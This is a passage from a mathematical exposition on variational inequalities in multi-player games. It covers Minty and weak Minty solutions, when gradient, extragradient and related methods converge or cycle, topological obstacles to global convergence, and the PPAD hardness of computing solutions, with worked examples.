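⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖² for some μ > 0 and every x in K.

If F is continuous, this makes x* the only solution of the VI, because the inner product at any other solution y* would have to be both zero and positive. A strong Minty solution is therefore the only quasi-Nash equilibrium and the only Nash equilibrium.

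### Minty solutions without monotonicity

Arefizadeh and Nedić's game with Jacobian rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), in which both actions are at least zero, has a strong Minty solution. At the origin,

⟨F(x), x⟩ = x_1² + 5x_1x_2 + x_2² ≥ ‖x‖²,

because x_1x_2 is never negative. But F is not monotone, since ⟨d, Jd⟩ = 1 − 5 + 1 = −3 for d = (1, −1). The Minty inequality is less demanding here because it compares every point with the origin only, and all steps from the origin have nonnegative components. If the players could choose actions down to −1, the step (1, −1) would be available and the origin would no longer be a Minty solution.

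Pseudomonotonicity is a condition on F that lies between monotonicity and the existence of a Minty solution. F is pseudomonotone if

⟨F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 implies ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y in K.

If y solves the VI, the first inequality holds for every x, so the second does too, and y is a Minty solution. All four concepts in the table therefore coincide when F is continuous and pseudomonotone, as they do when F is continuous and monotone.

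A positive function times a monotone map is pseudomonotone, because the positive factor doesn't change the signs of the inner products in the definition. For example, suppose two players share the cost −exp(−x_1² − x_1x_2 − x_2²). The game gradient is exp(−x_1² − x_1x_2 − x_2²) times the monotone map (2x_1 + x_2, x_1 + 2x_2), so the gradient is pseudomonotone. It is not monotone, because the cost is not convex in x_1 when x_1 is large.

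If the game gradient is pseudomonotone, we can apply the definition to two points that differ only in player i's action to show that ∇_i f_i is pseudomonotone in x_i. The integral argument then shows that f_i is pseudoconvex in x_i. The converse fails, as it does for monotonicity and convexity. The coordination game has convex costs but no Minty solution, so its game gradient can't be pseudomonotone.

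A Minty solution does not require pseudomonotonicity either. In the game with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), take y = (1, 1) and x = (2, 0.3). Then ⟨F(y), x − y⟩ = 0.2, but ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ = −1.81. This pair also violates quasimonotonicity, which requires the second inner product to be nonnegative whenever the first is strictly positive. Huang and Zhang state that on a closed and bounded set a Minty solution exists only if F is quasimonotone. This game is a counterexample when both actions are limited to the interval from 0 to 2.

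Some zero-sum games have Minty solutions for a different reason. Let player 1 minimise f(x, y) and player 2 maximise it, and let (x*, y*) be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that f is concave in y, and that for every y the tangent inequality in x holds at least when the comparison is with x*:

f(x*, y) ≥ f(x, y) + ⟨∇_x f(x, y), x* − x⟩.

Such a function is star-convex in x about x*. Adding this inequality to the corresponding one for player 2 shows that the Minty expression is at least f(x, y*) − f(x*, y). At an equilibrium, f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*) ≥ f(x*, y), so this difference is never negative.

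### The units of cost

The Minty property, like monotonicity, depends on the units the players use to measure their costs. If firm 2 in the market measures its costs in cents, the Minty expression for (4, 4) is −152.5 at outputs of (9, 3.5), so (4, 4) is no longer a Minty solution.

On a product set, x* is a Nash equilibrium if, for some positive weights r_i, it is a Minty solution of the VI with the weighted game gradient. When only player i deviates, the weighted inequality is the earlier one multiplied by r_i, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. For the market in cents, weights of 100 and 1 restore the Minty property. In the coordination game no positive weights work, because the inner products −4 and −2 become −2(r_1 + r_2) and −(r_1 + r_2), which are still negative.

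### Weakly coupled players

Arefizadeh and Nedić (2024), in *Non-monotone Variational Inequalities*, looked for conditions that guarantee solutions when the action sets are unbounded and F is not monotone. One of them, weak coupling, requires that each component of F respond more strongly to its own variable than to all the others together:

|∂F_i/∂x_i| > Σ_{j≠i} |∂F_i/∂x_j| for every i.

The Jacobian is then invertible by Gershgorin's circle theorem, which confines the eigenvalues of a matrix to discs around its diagonal entries. Suppose also that the players' actions are unconstrained and that ‖F(x)‖ grows without limit as ‖x‖ does. Then ‖F‖ attains its minimum at some point x̄. If F(x̄) were not zero, the inverse function theorem would give a nearby point z with F(z) = (1 − α)F(x̄) for some small α > 0, and ‖F(z)‖ would be less than ‖F(x̄)‖, a contradiction. So F(x̄) = 0, and x̄ is a quasi-Nash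 equilibrium. The growth condition rules out a cost such as eˣ, which meets the coupling condition but has no minimum.

Weak coupling alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because the absolute values remove the sign of the curvature. If two players have the costs −x_1² + x_1x_2 and −x_2² + x_1x_2 and can choose any real numbers, the only quasi-Nash equilibrium is the origin, where each player's choice maximizes their own cost given the other's choice. Arefizadeh and Nedić therefore also assume that a Minty solution exists, which guarantees a Nash equilibrium.

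If weak coupling holds at every point, however, the signs of the Jacobian's diagonal entries determine whether a quasi-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, without the Minty assumption. The diagonal entries are never zero, so by continuity each keeps the same sign everywhere. If all are positive, every own-action Hessian is positive definite by Gershgorin's theorem, so the costs are convex and any quasi-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If one is negative, some player's cost is strictly concave in one variable and has no minimum on the whole line, so there is no Nash equilibrium. The Minty assumption is also stronger than necessary in these games. For example, the market in cents is weakly coupled and its equilibrium is (4, 4), but that point is not a Minty solution.

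Another of their results establishes a Minty solution directly. Let φ be a strongly monotone map with constant μ, and let x̃ be the solution of its VI. If

‖φ(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ d‖x − x̃‖ for some d < μ and every x in K,

then x̃ is a Minty solution for F. Since ⟨φ(x), x − x̃⟩ is at least μ‖x − x̃‖² and replacing φ by F lowers it by at most d‖x − x̃‖², the margin is μ − d, and Arefizadeh and Nedić accordingly call x̃ a strong Minty solution.

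This result covers costs that are far from convex. Suppose we add the term 0.9(q1 − 4) sin(10(q1 − 4)) to the slope of firm 1's cost in the original market, where μ = 1. The term has absolute value at most 0.9|q1 − 4|, so (4, 4) is still a strong Minty solution and the only Nash equilibrium, even though the second derivative of firm 1's cost is about −6.5 near q1 = 4.94. However, the condition requires knowing the equilibrium in advance, because the allowed difference between F and φ shrinks to zero at x̃.

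### Weak Minty solutions

To extend convergence results for gradient methods to more games, Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, relaxed the Minty condition. They consider problems without constraints in which F is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. A solution x* of the VI meets their weak Minty condition if

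⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(x)‖² for every x,

for some ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1/(4L). With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary Minty condition. A positive ρ allows −F(x) to point somewhat away from x*, by more where F is large.

The relaxed condition no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium. Let player 1 minimise and player 2 maximise

f(x, y) = xy − 0.005x²,

where x and y can be any real numbers. The game gradient is F(x, y) = (y − 0.01x, −x), which is zero only at the origin. There the Minty expression is

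x(y − 0.01x) − xy = −0.01x²,

so the origin is not a Minty solution. But ‖F(x, y)‖² = (y − 0.01x)² + x² is at least x², and so

−0.01x² ≥ −0.01‖F(x, y)‖²,

which is the weak condition with ρ = 0.02. The largest singular value of the Jacobian, whose rows are (−0.01, 1) and (−1, 0), gives L ≈ 1.005. The upper limit 1/(4L) is then about 0.249, so ρ = 0.02 is well within the permitted range.

When player 2 plays 0, player 1's cost is −0.005x², which is highest at 0 and falls without limit as x moves in either direction. The origin is therefore not even a local Nash equilibrium, and since F has no other zero, the game has no Nash equilibrium. The origin still meets the weak condition if any positive number below about 0.059 replaces 0.005.

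The guarantee fails because the allowance depends on the length of the whole game gradient. If player 1 moves to x while player 2 stays at 0, player 1's own slope is only −0.01x, but player 2's component of F is −x, which makes the allowance large enough. With a single player who chooses one number, no other player's component can enlarge the allowance. If the slope at distance s from x* had the wrong sign, the weak condition would require its size to be at least 2s/ρ, which is more than 8Ls, but the Lipschitz condition limits it to Ls. So the slope cannot have the wrong sign, and a weak Minty solution for a single player is an ordinary one and hence a global minimum.

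Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that f(x*, y*) may be larger than f(x, y*), so that player 1 could gain by moving, and they promise only a stationary point. A related condition, negative comonotonicity, doesn't restore the guarantee either. It requires

⟨F(u) − F(v), u − v⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(u) − F(v)‖²

for every pair of points u and v. In the example F is linear, so the calculation for the origin applies to every pair, and the game is negatively comonotone as well.

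Arefizadeh and Nedić use "weak Minty solution" in a second sense, for a point x* with ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ η‖x − x*‖² for some negative η. If F is L-Lipschitz, every solution of the VI satisfies this with η = −L, including the maximum of −x², so the property does not distinguish equilibria from false solutions.

A game with only a weak Minty solution may still have a Nash equilibrium for other reasons. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an instance of von Neumann's ratio game, a zero-sum game from reinforcement learning, that has a weak Minty solution but no Minty solution. The payoff is a ratio of two expected values with a positive denominator. When one player changes strategy along a straight line, both expected values change linearly, so the slope of the ratio never changes sign. Each player's cost is therefore pseudoconvex in their own strategy, so every solution of the VI is a Nash equilibrium.

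## Where do gradient methods end up?

The simplest way to search for an equilibrium is to let all the players repeatedly adjust their own actions in the direction that lowers their own costs. Simultaneous gradient descent does this in steps of size η > 0:

x ← Proj_K(x − ηF(x)).

On a product set, the projection splits into one projection per player, so player i needs to know only their own action, action set and current derivative. The update leaves x unchanged exactly when x = Proj_K(x − ηF(x)), which is the projection form of the VI. The rest points of gradient descent are therefore the solutions of the VI for any step size. If F is continuous and the iterates converge, their limit is a solution. But the iterates may not converge, and if some cost functions are not convex, the limit may not be a Nash equilibrium.

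### Convergence under strong monotonicity

Suppose that F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz with constant L. Wadia and colleagues prove convergence by comparing one step from x with one step from the solution x*, which stays where it is. Projection never increases distances, so the new point x⁺ satisfies

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x* − η(F(x) − F(x*))‖²

= ‖x − x*‖² − 2η⟨F(x) − F(x*), x − x*⟩ + η²‖F(x) − F(x*)‖²

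≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖x − x*‖².

Each step multiplies the distance from x* by at most √(1 − 2ημ + η²L²). This factor is below 1 if η < 2μ/L², and it is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals √(1 − μ²/L²).

Some games attain the bound. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimise ½μx² + ωxy − ½μy² and player 2 chooses y to maximise it, so that F = (μx + ωy, μy − ωx) and L² = μ² + ω². Each gradient step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − ημ)² + η²ω², which equals the factor in the bound.

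In the original two-firm market, where μ = 1 and L = 3, the bound is too pessimistic. It is smallest for steps of 1/9, which reduce the distance to equilibrium by at least 6 per cent each time. With steps of ½, the bound allows the distance to grow by up to half each time, but it actually halves. Starting from (6, 0), the firms move to (6, 3), then to (4.5, 3), and continue towards the equilibrium at (4, 4).

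The market does better because its F is the gradient of a convex function. Such maps are co-coercive, which means that for some α > 0

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖²/α for all x and y.

With η = 1/α, the same proof shows that each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − μ/α. For the gradient of a convex function, α = L, so the factor is 1 − μ/L instead of 1 − μ²/L². Wadia and colleagues state that α = L works for every strongly monotone Lipschitz map, but in the zero-sum game above the smallest possible α is L²/μ, so the factor is again 1 − μ²/L².

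### When F is only monotone

If μ = 0, the only term in the proof that reduces the distance can vanish, and the term η²‖F(x) − F(x*)‖² can make the distance grow. This happens in the zero-sum game in which player 1 minimises xy and player 2 maximises it. Here F = (y, −x), so a step leads from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

F is perpendicular to the line from the players' current position to the equilibrium, so each step follows a tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and ends outside that circle. With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium grows by about 64 per cent in 100 steps. Shrinking the steps does not make the players converge. With steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, they end up circling the equilibrium at about 1.92 times their original distance from it.

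The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step first and then uses the derivatives found there to make the real step from the original point:

x̃ = Proj_K(x − ηF(x)), then x⁺ = Proj_K(x − ηF(x̃)).

In the game xy, the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), where F = (y + ηx, −x + ηy). The real step leads to ((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx), whose squared length is

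[(1 − η²)² + η²](x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²).

This factor is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. The derivatives at the trial point have turned further round the circle, so they point slightly inwards when applied from the original position.

The argument extends to every monotone Lipschitz F. Suppose that there are no constraints, so that x − x̃ = ηF(x). Expanding the square gives

‖x⁺ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2η⟨F(x̃), x̃ − x*⟩ − ‖x − x̃‖² + η²‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖².

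By monotonicity the inner product is not negative, and the last term is at most η²L²‖x − x̃‖². Hence

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(x)‖².

If η < 1/L, the distance to x* falls at every step until F(x) = 0. The proof uses monotonicity only to compare x̃ with x*, so it also works if x* is just a Minty solution, the case Huang and Zhang treat.

The proximal point method goes one step further and uses the derivatives at the new point itself, x⁺ = x − ηF(x⁺). It converges for every monotone F that has a solution, but each step requires solving an equation. In the game xy it multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + η²) = 1 − η² + η⁴ − ..., and the extragradient factor consists of the first three terms of this series. Optimistic gradient descent saves the second evaluation of F by reusing the previous one:

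x_{k+1} = x_k − 2ηF(x_k) + ηF(x_{k−1}).

The table compares the methods on the game xy. The optimistic factor is the long-run average per step and holds for η < ½.

| Method | Evaluations of F per step | Factor for the squared distance | Factor at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1 + η² | 1.0100 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.9901 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) | 0.9899 |
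| Proximal point | Must solve an equation | 1/(1 + η²) | 0.9901 |

Extragradient also has a better guarantee when F is strongly monotone but μ is small relative to L. Wadia and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − μ/(4L). If L = 100μ, this bound is 0.9975, compared with 0.9999 for gradient descent.

### Which equilibria attract the players?

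Without monotonicity there may be several solutions, and gradient descent may converge to some and move away from others. For small steps and unconstrained actions, gradient descent follows the gradient flow, in which x moves continuously with velocity −F(x). Near a solution x*, F(x) is approximately J(x − x*), where J is the game Jacobian at x*. If all eigenvalues of J have positive real parts, the flow converges to x* from every nearby starting point. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, almost every nearby starting point leads away from x*.

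Each player's own second derivatives determine whether a solution is a local Nash equilibrium, but the eigenvalues also depend on how the players affect each other, so the two tests can give different results. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows how the tests are related in different classes of games. In the table, a differential Nash equilibrium is a solution at which every own-action Hessian is positive definite.

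| Class of game | Is every attracting solution a differential Nash equilibrium? | Does every differential Nash equilibrium attract? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential games | Yes | No |
| Two-player zero-sum games | No | Yes |
| Other games | Not always | Not always |

In a potential game, J is symmetric. If its eigenvalues are positive, J is positive definite, and so are the own-action Hessians on its diagonal. The converse fails in the coordination game with three equilibria, where the own-action Hessians are positive but J has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Gradient steps move the players away from the equilibrium at (0, 0) along the line x_1 = x_2. With small steps, they reach (1, 1) if x_1 + x_2 starts positive and (−1, −1) if it starts negative.

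In a two-player zero-sum game, the cross effects cancel in the symmetric part of J, which leaves only the own-action Hessians. If both are positive definite, all eigenvalues of J have positive real parts, so the equilibrium attracts nearby trajectories.

In other games, gradient descent may move away from the only equilibrium. One example is Arefizadeh and Nedić's game with Jacobian rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), modified so that the players can choose any real numbers. The costs are convex and F is zero only at the origin, so the origin is the only Nash equilibrium. But the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about 3.45 and −1.45, and the negative eigenvalue makes gradient descent move away from the origin from almost every starting point. In the original game, where actions must be at least zero, the origin is a strong Minty solution, and gradient descent with small steps reaches it from every starting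 point.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if each player's step size is below 1/L, gradient descent converges to such a saddle only from a set of starting points of measure zero. They also sampled games in which players control a linear system and minimize quadratic costs, and found many whose global Nash equilibrium is such a saddle. Policy gradient methods would almost never converge to these equilibria.

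### An attracting solution that is not an equilibrium

Let player 1 minimise and player 2 maximise

f(x, y) = −½x² − 2xy − (3/2)y².

The game gradient F = (−x − 2y, 2x + 3y) has a Jacobian with rows (−1, −2) and (2, 3). Its trace is 2 and its determinant is 1, so it has the double eigenvalue 1, and the origin attracts every starting point. But when y = 0, player 1's cost is −½x², which is highest at x = 0, so player 1 ends up at the worst possible response to player 2.

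The origin attracts because player 2 reacts to player 1. Suppose player 1 starts at x = 1 and player 2 at y = 0. At first player 1 moves away from zero. Meanwhile player 2 lowers y, which raises the slope of player 1's cost. When x reaches about 1.21 and y about −0.61, that slope becomes positive and player 1 turns back. If player 2 kept y at zero, player 1 would never return.

This game has no Nash equilibrium, even if both actions must lie between −1 and 1. Against any y, player 1 prefers an end of the interval, but player 2's best response to x is y = −⅔x, which makes player 1 prefer the opposite end. The origin is the only solution of the VI on this square, so any method that solves the VI must converge there. Extragradient also does so for η < 1, because its update matrix has the repeated eigenvalue 1 − η + η², which is below 1.

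In the simultaneous game, player 1 has a reason to deviate from the origin. One can defend the origin as the outcome of a different game, in which player 1 moves first and takes player 2's response into account. If player 1 commits to x and player 2 answers with −⅔x, player 1's loss is x²/6, which is lowest at zero.

Mazumdar and colleagues constructed continuous families of games with attractors of this kind, both zero-sum and general-sum. The example above belongs to their zero-sum family, with the players' roles swapped. An open range of coefficients produces the same behaviour, so small changes in the costs don't remove it.

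### Removing the rotation

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, traced the problem to the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, ½(J − Jᵀ), which makes the gradient flow rotate. Earlier methods were designed to damp this rotation because it slows convergence. But three of them (consensus optimisation, the symplectic gradient adjustment, and gradient descent with different speeds for the two players) can still converge to points that are not equilibria.

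Their own method, local symplectic surgery, removes the rotation entirely near a solution. Where J is invertible, its simplest form replaces F by

½(F + JᵀJ⁻¹F).

Near a solution x*, F is approximately J(x − x*), so the replacement is approximately ½(J + Jᵀ)(x − x*). In a zero-sum game, the only nonzero blocks of ½(J + Jᵀ) are the players' own-action Hessians. The solution is therefore attracting exactly when all of these Hessians are positive definite, which means it is a differential Nash equilibrium. According to *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*, every local Nash equilibrium is of this kind in almost every zero-sum game, so the restriction rarely excludes any.

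In the example above, the replacement is (−x, 3y). Player 2 still moves to zero, but player 1 now keeps moving away from zero.

The theorem assumes two players, no constraints, a three times continuously differentiable payoff with bounded slopes, and no solution at which J has an eigenvalue with zero real part. It also assumes that the correction never cancels F away from a solution, although a time-varying term can remove this last condition. The theorem identifies which solutions can attract the method, but it does not guarantee convergence. In a game without a local Nash equilibrium, the method has no point to converge to. In a test game with three local Nash equilibria and one other solution, gradient descent and the earlier methods could end at any of the four, while surgery reached only the equilibria.

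The construction depends on the game being zero-sum. In a potential game, J is already symmetric, so the method changes nothing near a solution. The coordination game's equilibrium at (0, 0) therefore still repels it.

### Cycles that attract

Gradient flows in games can also approach a cycle and stay near it. Mazumdar and colleagues noted in 2018 that the gradient flow of a two-player game can follow Van der Pol's equation, a classic model of an electrical oscillator, and that a three-player game can produce the chaotic Lorenz system. Two players in an almost bilinear zero-sum game are already enough for a cycle. Let player 1 minimise and player 2 maximise

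f(x, y) = xy + ε(x⁴/12 − x²/2)

for a small ε > 0. Under the gradient flow, x changes at the rate −y − ε(x³/3 − x) and y at the rate x. Differentiating the first rate and inserting the second gives

x″ + ε(x² − 1)x′ + x = 0,

which is Van der Pol's equation. Every trajectory that does not start at the origin approaches the same cycle, on which x swings between about −2 and 2. The VI's only solution is the origin, and the cycle doesn't pass through it.

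Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, show that switching to a more sophisticated gradient method does not solve this problem. They study methods whose step sizes tend to zero but have an infinite sum, with or without random errors in the derivatives. These include gradient descent, extragradient, optimistic and proximal point methods, and versions in which the players take turns. Extragradient with step size η evaluates F at a point η‖F(x)‖ away from x, so its direction differs from that of gradient descent by an amount that vanishes with η. In the long run, all these methods follow the same gradient flow. If they start near one of its attractors, they converge with high probability to that attractor, which may be a cycle that contains no solutions.

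Extragradient converges on xy with any fixed step size below 1, but this does not carry over to nearby games. In the Van der Pol game, extragradient with a fixed step size η converges to the origin from nearby only if η is larger than about ε. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by about 0.983. With η = 0.05 the factor is about 1.0025, so the iterates move away. Step sizes that shrink to zero eventually fall below any such threshold. Even when extragradient converges to the origin, it has not found an equilibrium, because player 1's second derivative there is −ε.

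Hsieh and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which a desirable solution attracts nearby points but is surrounded by a repelling cycle. If the derivatives are noisy enough, the noise is likely to drive the method away from the solution. Even in exactly bilinear games, random errors can keep extragradient from converging unless one reduces the noise or adjusts the two step sizes separately.

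### A topological obstacle

Cycles and false attractors are failures of particular methods. Soleymani and colleagues identify an obstacle that applies to every continuous method of a certain kind. Their example is a quadratic zero-sum game in which each player chooses a point in the cube [0, 1]³. Player 1 chooses x and maximises, and player 2 chooses y and minimises,

φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖², where φ(x) = x_1x_2 − x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 − x_2.

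Player 2 controls only y, so player 2's first-order condition holds exactly when y = x. The distance term then has slope zero for player 1, whose payoff slopes are

(x_2 − x_3, x_1 + x_3 − 1, x_2 − x_1).

The solutions are the pairs (z, z) where z is either the centre of the cube or a point on the loop of six edges through the corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1), (0,0,1) and back to (0,0,0). On the first edge, for example, z = (t, 0, 0) and the slopes are (0, t − 1, −t). The first coordinate has slope zero, and the other two are at their lower bounds with nonpositive slopes, as the condition for a maximising player requires.

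Suppose a method applies continuous maps to the set of joint actions and leaves every solution unchanged. By the theorem, these maps can't make the whole solution set a stable global attractor. In other words, the solution set has some neighbourhood that no fixed number of steps brings every starting point into.

The proof uses the hole in the loop. Within the full set of joint actions, the loop can shrink continuously to a point. If N steps of the method brought every joint action into either a thin tube around the loop or a small ball around the isolated solution, applying those N steps to the loop as it shrinks would shrink it to a point inside the tube. This is impossible because the loop runs once around the tube.

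A shorter proof for this game does not need the loop. The set of joint actions is connected, so its image under a continuous method is also connected. That image contains both the loop and the isolated solution, so it can't fit inside two separate neighbourhoods of them. The same argument rules out a stable global attractor in any game on a convex set whose solution set is disconnected, including the coordination game with three equilibria. The loop is needed only when the solution set is connected. Soleymani and colleagues cite such a case, a finite game published by Milionis and others in 2023 whose mixed-strategy equilibria form a single circle.

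The theorem still allows gradient descent to reach a solution from every starting point, as it does in the coordination game when the steps are small. The attraction there is not uniform, because a start close to the repelling equilibrium can take arbitrarily long to move away. The theorem also does not rule out methods that converge to one selected solution, move along the solution set, make random choices or jump. Methods with memory, such as momentum, can avoid the obstacle only if including the memory changes the shape of their attractor. Soleymani and colleagues show that the obstacle remains under small changes in the payoffs and small errors in the solutions, so it does not depend on one exact set of coefficients.

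None of the solutions in the example is even a local Nash equilibrium. The function φ is constant along each edge of the loop, so player 1 gains ½s² by moving a distance s away from y. At the centre, player 1's payoff curves upwards in some directions. The result therefore concerns methods that look for all solutions of the VI, whether or not they are equilibria.

### Methods that find one solution

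STON'R, short for "stay on the ridge", follows a path from a corner of the joint action set to a single solution. Daskalakis and others introduced it in 2023 for two-player zero-sum games. In June 2026, Kosohorská and colleagues showed that its convergence proof uses only the properties of F, so the method also works for general-sum games with any number of players.

The method takes the coordinates of the joint action one at a time. A coordinate is satisfied if it meets the first-order condition on its interval. To satisfy the next coordinate, the method moves along a curve on which the earlier coordinates stay satisfied. If a coordinate with zero slope reaches an end of its interval, or a coordinate at an end is about to violate the condition, the method changes which coordinates it keeps at zero slope. It may also have to return to an earlier coordinate.

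In the two-firm market with quantities between 0 and 12, the path starts at (0, 0). Firm 1 raises its output until its slope is zero, at (6, 0). Firm 2 then raises its output while firm 1 keeps its own slope at zero, so the path follows firm 1's best-response line, 2q1 + q2 = 12, and ends at (4, 4), where firm 2's slope is also zero.

The guarantee requires action sets that are boxes or can be suitably transformed into one, and both F and its Jacobian must be Lipschitz. It also requires that the direction of the path be unique, that only one coordinate at a time trigger a change, and that the Jacobian show when a coordinate starts or stops being satisfied. Under these conditions, the finite-step version reaches any desired VI gap, although the theorem gives no practical bound on the number of steps. The topological obstacle does not apply because the path always starts at the same corner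 and leads to one solution.

The solution STON'R finds may still not be an equilibrium. Kosohorská and colleagues tested it on a game in which each player's only equilibrium strategy is to randomise according to the Cantor distribution, which spreads probability over a fractal set. STON'R found the solution (0, 0.497), which is not a local Nash equilibrium. It did find a local or global equilibrium in several other test games.

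Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, turn an unconstrained zero-sum game into an ordinary minimisation problem. Let player 1 minimise and player 2 maximise f(x, y). For a sufficiently large p, they define

g(x, y) = max over v of [f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖²] − f(x, y).

This is the most player 2 could gain by moving to v, after subtracting a term that grows with the square of the distance. It is zero exactly when player 2's slope is zero. The method runs gradient descent in both x and y on P = f + ρg, where the penalty ρg keeps player 2 close to a point of zero slope.

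For the attracting example above, p = 5 and ρ = 8 give

P(x, y) = x²/6 + (2x + 3y)²/3.

P is bowl-shaped with its minimum at the origin, so gradient descent on P converges there without rotation. The origin is the same false equilibrium as before.

For general payoffs, the method finds a point where the lengths of the two players' gradients add up to at most ε, using about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that the gradient of f is Lipschitz, player 2's payoff has a finite maximum at the starting x, and the points with low values of P stay in one bounded region for all large ρ. Near points where player 2's gradient is zero, that gradient must also change at least in proportion to small movements in y. This holds if player 2's own-action Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at such points in the region. The eigenvalues may have either sign, so player 2 may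 be at a maximum, a minimum or a saddle.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two quadratic games with 3 and 30 variables. It reached a total gradient length of 10⁻⁶ after 14,586 and 9,910 gradient evaluations, respectively. Simultaneous gradient descent diverged with all three pairs of step sizes tested. In the smaller game, the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −1, −1 and 1, and the last two belong to player 2. When each entry is weighted by its player's step size, the sum is always negative, so some eigenvalue has a negative real part and the solution is unstable. Player 2's payoff has no finite maximum in these games, so the theorem does not cover them as stated, but P is a convex quadratic function and gradient descent on it still converges. At the solution it finds, player 1 is at a maximum of their own cost and player 2 is at a saddle, so each could gain by moving slightly.

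## How hard is it to compute a solution?

If K is closed, bounded and convex and F is continuous, the VI has a solution, but the proof from Brouwer's theorem gives no practical way to find it. Searching a grid is impractical in high dimensions, since ten values for each of 50 variables give 10⁵⁰ points. Whether a much faster method exists depends on F and the shape of K.

### Approximate solutions and polynomial time

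An exact solution may have infinitely many digits. For example, a player with the convex cost x³/3 − x/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 has only one best choice, 1/√2. Algorithms therefore look for an ε-approximate solution, a point in K whose VI gap is at most ε. In a convex game, such a point is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

A polynomial-time algorithm runs in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of its input. Writing down an accuracy of ε = 10⁻²⁰ takes only about 20 digits, so the running time must be polynomial in the number of variables d and in log(1/ε). Time polynomial in 1/ε is a much weaker guarantee, because a running time proportional to 1/ε grows tenfold with each further digit of accuracy.

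### Brouwer's theorem and PPAD

A proof of Brouwer's theorem in two dimensions shows why the search can take so long. Let K be a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, and let g be a continuous map from K into itself, such as the projection step that takes x to Proj_K(x − tF(x)). Every point of K is a weighted average of the corners, and g changes the three weights. We divide K into small triangles and give each of their vertices a colour i for which the weight on corner i is positive and g does not increase it. If a small triangle has vertices of all three colours, then by continuity g barely increases any weight there. Since the weights add up to one, g also barely decreases any of them, so every point of this triangle is an approximate fixed point.

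To find such a triangle, we can walk through K, crossing only edges with one end of colour 1 and the other of colour 2. The side of K between corners 1 and 2 has only these two colours, so it contains an odd number of such edges, and we start the walk at one of them. Each time we enter a small triangle, either its third vertex has colour 3 and the search ends, or we can leave through exactly one other edge. We never return to a triangle we have crossed. A walk that leads back out of K uses two of the edges on that side. Since their number is odd, at least one walk ends at a triangle with all three colours.

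In d dimensions the number of small cells grows exponentially with d, and the walk may pass through a large share of them. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou turned this kind of search into a general problem, End-of-the-Line. Its input is a pair of short programs that describe a directed graph with up to 2ᴺ nodes. For any node, one program computes the next node and the other computes the previous one, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node exists because the path from the given node must end.

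PPAD is the class of search problems that we can translate into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it in this way, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding an ε-approximate solution of a VI with a Lipschitz F belongs to PPAD under mild technical conditions. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

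### Monotone game gradients

If F is monotone and continuous, a single evaluation can rule out half of the candidates. Every solution x* is then also a Minty solution, so for any point a in K

⟨F(a), a − x*⟩ ≥ 0.

All solutions therefore lie on one side of the plane through a that is perpendicular to F(a). With one variable, this is ordinary bisection: if the slope at a is positive, we look to the left. With more variables, the ellipsoid method starts from a large ball that contains K. It evaluates F at the centre, discards the half that can't contain a solution, and encloses the other half in a new ellipsoid. Each ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2d+2)) times the volume of the one before. With 50 variables, about 11,700 rounds reduce the volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰, the same reduction as shrinking every side of a 50-dimensional box to a tenth of its length.

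Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p*, state what such methods achieve when F is bounded and Lipschitz. In time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), an algorithm returns either an ε-approximate solution or two points x and y with

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ < 0,

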